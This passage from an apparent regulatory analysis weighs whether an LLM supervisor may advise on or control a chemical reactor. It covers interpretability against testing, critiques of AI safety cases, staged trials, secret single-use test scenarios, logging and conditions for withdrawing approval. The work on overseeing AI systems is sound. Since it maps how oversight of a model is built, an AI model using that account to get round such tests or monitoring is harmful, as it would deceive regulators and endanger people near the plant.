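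| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | Voluntary standard, used as a benchmark | No, if the supervisor performs a safety function | A specification, a controlled development process, and an analysis of the fix's effects |
| IEC 61508, third edition, with TS 22440 | Drafts | No | Evidence that an LLM can be class II, and independent assessment |
| EU AI Act | Law; high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Possibly outside the high-risk category; otherwise no | A legal classification, test thresholds set in advance, instructions, logs, human oversight, a plan for model changes |
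| EU Machinery Regulation | Law, applies from 20 January 2027 | Probably outside the rule on self-evolving safety components | A legal classification and, if the rule applies, an outside assessment |
| British workplace law | Law | No | A risk assessment, and an argument that the owner has done all that is reasonably practicable |
| US process safety management rule | Law for sites above set quantities of chemicals | No | A documented review of the change, updated operating procedures, control over supplier updates |
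| British, US and Canadian nuclear rules | Law and published expectations | Not applicable to a chemical reactor; on a nuclear plant, no | Evidence of how the supplier built the model, independent checks, a defined role for licensed operators |

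## What a regulator should require

The law makes the owner responsible for a reactor's safety but gives little guidance on what evidence about an LLM should count. People who study AI in medicine and criminal justice have argued for years over whether the developer of an opaque model should have to explain it, test it, or replace it with something simpler. Most of their arguments also apply to process control, although there are far fewer reactor emergencies to learn from than hospital patients.

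### Interpretable models or tested ones

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that where mistakes are serious, developers should build an interpretable model that people can check directly, such as a short list of rules, rather than try to explain a model nobody can follow. A separate explanation can never match the model completely, because if it did, it could replace the model. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

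Rudin argues that simple models can be as accurate as complex ones when the data have meaningful, well-organised inputs, contrary to a common assumption. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county.

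She considers a ban on black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require developers to report how well interpretable alternatives performed. She concedes that the ban could discourage useful work if regulators applied it too broadly.

The ban could already block some LLM supervisors. In Alhazmi's Tennessee Eastman campaign, conventional advanced control and the best LLMs each passed all 39 episodes. A developer can reply that conventional control copes only with the upsets its designers foresaw. An assessor would need to test that claim, and could do so by running both systems on the same new upsets and counting the cases where only one fails. Suppose the LLM fails on 4 upsets that the conventional controller handles, and the conventional controller fails on 16 that the LLM handles. If the two were equally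 reliable, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time, so the developer would have a good case for the LLM.

A regulator should therefore adopt at least the weaker rule. Comparing the language model with a simpler controller takes little extra work once a simulator exists, and an owner who rejects one that performs as well should have to explain why.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share Rudin's distrust of explanations, but their remedy is for developers to validate medical AI rigorously, both internally and externally. They caution against requiring explainability. The history of medicine supports this view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Surgeons had a plausible theory for removing as much breast tissue as possible in cancer patients,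 but clinical trials later showed it was wrong.

Both sides can cite a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015. A neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. In the data they did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the effect of asthma. Defenders of testing can answer that the network was right about patients who received the usual care for their condition. They can add that it would have been dangerous only if a hospital had used it to decide who needs intensive care, and that a test of that use would have exposed the problem.

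A model trained on old plant records might similarly learn that high-pressure alarms rarely matter, because operators have always dealt with them. An explanation might reveal this mistake early, but only a test in which operators don't intervene would show how often the mistake leads to a wrong command.

Testing is therefore the better basis for a claim about how often something fails. But medical researchers can often count outcomes in thousands of real patients, while the dossier's reactor has only 12 real upsets a year. So most of the evidence has to come from a simulator, and the developer also has to show that the simulator is accurate.

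### A smaller role for explanations, or no LLM at all

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply to Ghassemi and other critics that developers can use both testing and explanation. They agree that explanations cannot replace trials. But trials are slow and expensive, and their patients are often unrepresentative, so developers can save effort by using explanations to discard implausible models before a trial begins.

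They also point out that users can judge an explanation more easily when each input has a clear meaning, like a patient's blood glucose, than when the inputs are pixels. Plant readings also have clear meanings, which makes suspicious scores easier to spot. But the two steam-valve controllers described earlier had identical, sensible-looking scores, and only one was safe. Regulators should therefore accept explanations as grounds for rejecting a model but never for approving one. A misleading explanation could then delay the developer of a good model, but the tests could still catch a bad model that an explanation made look safe.

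The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies would keep LLMs out of safety decisions. The best argument for this is that nobody can specify or verify what an LLM will do in an emergency, while conventional protection systems work well and engineers know how to test them. This is convincing for the decision to trip a reactor, and for any design in which people are safe only if the model answers correctly. It is less convincing for a model that advises operators or changes setpoints on a plant whose conventional protection is good enough. Such a model could prevent needless shutdowns, and its mistakes would usually lead to lost production rather than deaths.

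### Criticism of AI safety cases

A regulator that asks for a safety case must also be able to recognize a bad one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares the safety cases that researchers have proposed for advanced AI with the older practice in aerospace, nuclear power and other industries. Its main criticism is that AI developers make the argument too late. They test a finished model, find nothing dangerous and conclude that it is safe to release. Aerospace engineers also test finished parts, such as how propellers withstand bird strikes, but their case for safety also rests on design decisions made throughout development.

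Feakins and colleagues also find claims without arguments. One published example cites evidence for its claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough. The dossier has the same gap. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

They would have the developer first list the hazards, then remove those it can, reduce the others, and record what risk remains and who accepts it. In the dossier's case, a list made at the start would probably have included changes in feed composition, and an engineer might then have noticed that the supervisor had no composition reading.

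This criticism is right about when the work should happen, but it doesn't establish how much evidence is enough. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for LLMs. But counting failures is practical for a supervisor that acts about once a month, so a regulator has no reason to abandon quantitative evidence.

They also object to turning safety-case arguments into rigid standards, because a good argument depends on the particular system. A regulator can allow for this by refusing any applicant that fails a fixed requirement, and approving the others only if they make a convincing argument for their own plant.

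We disagree with their criticism of a proposal to review a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. They note that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have rejected the method, but a developer has little incentive to look for weaknesses in its own evidence. An assessor who has to write the best argument against approval is more likely to ask, for example, why none of the simulated sensors ever fails.

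### What each degree of authority needs

In the usual process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a regulator bases its decision on the reviewed case. The reviewer has to be independent in practice. Rudin compares companies that sell opaque models with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, because neither bore the consequences of its own mistakes. To keep the reviewer independent, the regulator should choose it, and the developer should pay for the review through a fee.

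How much evidence the developer needs depends on what the model is allowed to do:

| Authority | Evidence required | Who produces it | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | A trial with real operators on a training simulator, including some deliberately wrong advice | The developer runs the trial; the assessor chooses the wrong advice | Operators do worse with the advice than without it, or have too little time to check it |
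| Setpoint | All the conditions in the next subsection | Developer, owner and assessor | The plant is safe only if the LLM is right, a permitted action can defeat the protection, or the model can change without notice |
| Actuator | Everything required for setpoint authority, plus a proof that conventional equipment keeps the plant safe whatever the model commands | The developer; a separate team checks the proof | There is no such proof, or no conventional controller that can take over |
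| Protection | No evidence available today would be enough | – | Always refused |

The advisory trial tests the operator and the model together. In *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) used a hazard analysis to identify risks from LLM tools and from how people work with them. They recommend validation and training for the engineers who use such tools, but say researchers still need to find out whether these measures work in practice.

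The developer should run the trial both with and without the explanation shown beside the advice. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of AI that supports doctors' decisions, cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. If operators catch 54 of 60 wrong recommendations without the explanation and 45 with it, the developer should remove the explanation from the screen.

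Before letting a model command actuators, a regulator would need proof resembling the simplex guarantee described earlier. Today, it might allow this on a test rig where the worst possible command cannot hurt anyone, but not on a hazardous process.

### Conditions for setpoint authority

The developer begins with a claim that specifies the harm, the plant, how often the harm may occur and the confidence in that estimate. The claim needs separate figures for upsets that the supervisor mishandles and for trips that it causes when no action was needed. The plant's owner supplies an operating profile from plant records, including quiet periods.

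The owner then designs the protection system without relying on the LLM supervisor to prevent accidents. Every abnormal situation that could cause a release counts as a demand on the system, even if the supervisor would probably have prevented it. The owner also adds the demands that the supervisor might create. On the dossier's reactor, suppose the hazard study finds that 2 of the 12 yearly situations could cause a release, and tests limit needless trips to 1.2 a year. If the protection system fails once in 1,000 demands and an independent relief valve fails once in 100, a release would happen about once in 31,000 years. If all 12 situations could cause a release, one would happen about once in 7,600 years, and the owner would need better protection to meet a target of once in 10,000 years.

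This is stricter than IEC 61511. We would at first withhold even the factor-of-10 credit that the standard allows, so that the plant stays safe if the model changes or its server fails. An owner could apply for the credit later, using operating records as evidence.

The owner must also check that the protection system still acts in time for every setpoint and combination of functions the supervisor may choose. If one permitted combination fills a vessel before the trip can stop the flow, a good test record doesn't make the system safe.

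After the developer has frozen the whole system, the assessor draws secret held-out scenarios from the operating profile. Each set is valid for only one test. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier receives every scenario during the test, so its contract must forbid it from keeping them or training on them.

Testing then moves to the real reactor in stages:

1. The supervisor reads live data for a year, but nobody acts on its proposals. Engineers recreate each real upset in the simulator and compare the results.
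2. Operators see the proposals and decide whether to use them.
3. The supervisor changes setpoints itself within a narrow range, while an operator watches.
4. The range widens to the full approved limits.

The first year would yield only about 12 upsets. Even if the simulator matched all of them, it could be misleading in up to 22% of upsets, at 95% confidence. The trial can therefore reveal obvious mismatches, but it cannot establish a low failure rate.

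Once the supervisor is in service, its version, settings, prompt and validator stay fixed. A change to any of these should trigger the retest described earlier, with new held-out scenarios.

The regulator should require the owner to record every prompt, response, validator decision and plant reading around each action. The owner should also report any trip the supervisor caused, any dangerous proposal the validator blocked and any unannounced change to the model. Lee and colleagues propose a registry in which oversight bodies can compare safety cases and trace changes. The registry should also hold these incident reports for LLM supervisors, because reactors that use the same model share its faults.

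The regulator should set the conditions for withdrawing approval in advance. If approval is based on a rate of at most 1.2 needless trips a year, four or more in one year would have only a 3% chance, so after four the regulator should suspend the supervisor until someone finds the cause.

Some of these conditions come from existing rules. Those marked "new" are proposals based on the evidence in earlier sections:

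| Condition | Who supplies it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claim with a frequency and a confidence level | Developer | The EU AI Act requires test thresholds for high-risk systems; Buhl and colleagues give an example of a numerical risk limit; the separate figure for needless trips is new |
| Comparison with a simpler controller | Developer | Proposed by Rudin; the cybersecurity agencies also advise owners to consider established technology first |
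| Protection designed without credit for the LLM | Owner | New, and stricter than IEC 61511 |
| Secret held-out scenarios | Assessor | Ghassemi and colleagues propose external validation for medical AI; secrecy and single use are new |
| Validated simulator and staged trials | Developer and owner | The cybersecurity agencies advise staged tests; the comparison with a year of real upsets is new |
| Fixed version, prompt and settings | Developer and supplier | New as an explicit rule, although American process safety law already requires owners to review changes at covered sites |
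| Reassessment after a change | Developer and assessor | Existing law and standards require it for some changes; new scenarios every time are a new proposal |
| Logs and incident reports | Owner | The AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems; Lee and colleagues propose a registry of safety cases; sharing incidents through it is new |
| Withdrawal at a stated number of incidents | Regulator | New |

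### When a developer may use explanations

None of the conditions for setpoint authority requires an explanation. A regulator should still let developers use explanations for three purposes, provided the explanation method first passes a test for each purpose it is used for.

One use of explanations is to look for hazards. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases. Rudin describes a case in which researchers found that a neural network reading X-rays was relying on the word "portable", which appeared on images from a certain type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's body. She says even an explanation added afterwards would have revealed this.

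The developer should show that a method finds known faults before relying on it for this purpose. The assessor could prepare 40 versions of the supervisor's input and secretly swap two sensor labels in half of them. A method that flags 16 of the 20 altered versions and 3 of the 20 normal ones is useful, while one that flags 10 of each is no better than guessing.

Explanations can also help investigate a failure. Investigators can test an explanation with the replay experiment or activation edit described earlier. Until they show that changing the suspected cause affects the mistake and that unrelated changes do not, an incident report should describe the explanation as a guess.

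Finally, explanations can suggest which situations to simulate. The developer can check whether this works by running, say, 200 tests chosen with the explanations and 200 chosen without them. If the first set reveals 12 failures and the second reveals 3, the explanations are worth using. The developer records the failures in the hazard log but, as with other targeted tests, doesn't count these runs towards the failure rate.

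A developer may not use an explanation to reduce the number of held-out scenarios, excuse a failure or argue that an untested situation is safe.

### Objections

A supporter of LLM supervisors could say that these conditions are unfairly strict compared with those for human operators, who qualify through training, examinations and supervised shifts without having to pass hundreds of secret emergency tests first. People's explanations of their own decisions are also unreliable.

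This is partly true. If the present crew mishandles one upset in 20, a regulator would be unreasonable to reject a supervisor because it has not demonstrated a rate of one in 1,000. The dossier has to support that rate only because the developer chose to claim it. The assessor should put experienced operators through some of the same scenarios on a training simulator, so that the regulator can compare the supervisor with the people it would replace.

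But the evidence about human operators is better than it looks. Plants have decades of accident and trip records, so an owner knows roughly how often crews fail. An operator's skills also don't change overnight, as a model's can when its supplier releases an update. Most importantly, different crews make different mistakes, whereas an unusual feed that causes a model to make a mistake at one reactor may cause the same mistake at all fifty reactors that receive the feed.

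Another objection is that strict rules can lead to deaths. In the Tennessee Eastman campaign, the main LLM prevented all 15 trips that happened under the basic loops alone. Each year of testing delays that benefit by a year.

How much safety is lost by delaying an LLM supervisor depends on how good the plant's protection already is. If a reactor already meets a limit of one release in 10,000 years without the LLM, a year's delay adds at most one ten-thousandth to the expected number of releases, plus the risk from extra shutdowns and restarts. The potential gain from the LLM is large only when the protection is poor. If a protection system faces 12 demands a year and fails on 5 in every 1,000, a release would happen about every 17 years. A supervisor that handled nine out of ten upsets would reduce that to about one every 170 years, which is still far too often. The owner of such a plant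 should improve the protection first, and could use the LLM as an adviser in the meantime.

Suppliers may also refuse to keep a model unchanged, because old versions cost money to run and a chemical plant is a small customer for a large AI company. The owner can look for a contract that keeps one version available for several years, or run a model with published weights on its own machines. Such a model may be less capable, but in the Tennessee Eastman campaign the cheapest model passed as many episodes as the most expensive one. Thirty-nine episodes are too few to show that the two are equally reliable, so the owner would still have to test the chosen model.

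If no supplier agrees and no suitable model is available to run locally, the regulator should reject the application. As a safeguard, the owner can send the model a fixed set of test questions daily and return the supervisor to advisory use if the pattern of answers changes.

Small operators can reasonably complain about cost. Running the tests is cheap, but a detailed simulator, a year of staged trials and an outside assessor are expensive. A vendor that sells the same supervisor for many similar units could pay for most of this once. Each site would then need its own operating profile and protection study, and a smaller set of scenarios. Regulators could also maintain shared scenarios for common types of equipment. Buhl and colleagues warn that regulators and developers still have to build the capacity to review safety cases, and shared scenarios would also reduce that review work.

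Some small plants will still find the required evidence too expensive. They can use an LLM only to advise operators, or install a conventional controller. Accepting weaker evidence from small plants would be unfair to their neighbours, because a release from a small company's reactor can do as much harm as one from a large company's.

### The decision on the dossier

On present evidence, the regulator should let the developer connect the supervisor to live data for a year, with no way to send commands back. This lets the developer compare the simulator with real upsets and adds almost no risk. Operators may see the supervisor's advice once the supervisor has passed the advisory trial.

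The regulator should refuse setpoint authority for now. It should also reject the claim that the supervisor mishandles fewer than 1 in 1,000 situations, because 299 passes out of 300 and a rerun of the same tests do not support it. The feature score for valve position and the concept score for "sticking valve" can help in choosing what to test next, but they are not evidence of safety.

To apply again for setpoint authority, the developer must supply:

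1. A definition of "mishandles", the type of harm covered, and an operating profile that includes quiet periods and faulty sensors.
2. A hazard log that starts with changes in feed composition and covers failures of the new composition analyser.
3. The owner's calculation that the plant meets its risk target without the LLM, and a check that no permitted action can defeat the protection.
4. A contract or local installation that keeps the model and its settings fixed.
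5. Results of the replay experiments on the original failure, and of new tests with composition changes that played no part in the fix.
6. A comparison with conventional advanced control and with the present operators.
7. A clean result on the assessor's held-out scenarios.
8. A report on the year with live data, including every upset in which the simulator and the reactor disagreed.

The size of the held-out test depends on what the developer wants to claim. If it keeps its claim of 1 in 1,000, it needs about 4,440 new upsets without a failure, even if the original 300 match the operating profile. We advise claiming 1 in 100 instead, which takes about 170 new upsets without a failure if the original 300 match the profile and about 470 if they do not. The developer also needs about 250 quiet disturbances without a trip to show that the supervisor adds no more than 1.2 needless trips a year.

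Even the larger of these two tests would cost less than $2,000 at the price Alhazmi paid per episode. If the supervisor passes and the other seven items are in order, the regulator should let it change setpoints within a narrow range but give it no safety credit. If the supervisor fails one of the upsets, the developer may repair it and test it again on new scenarios, but the failure goes on its record.
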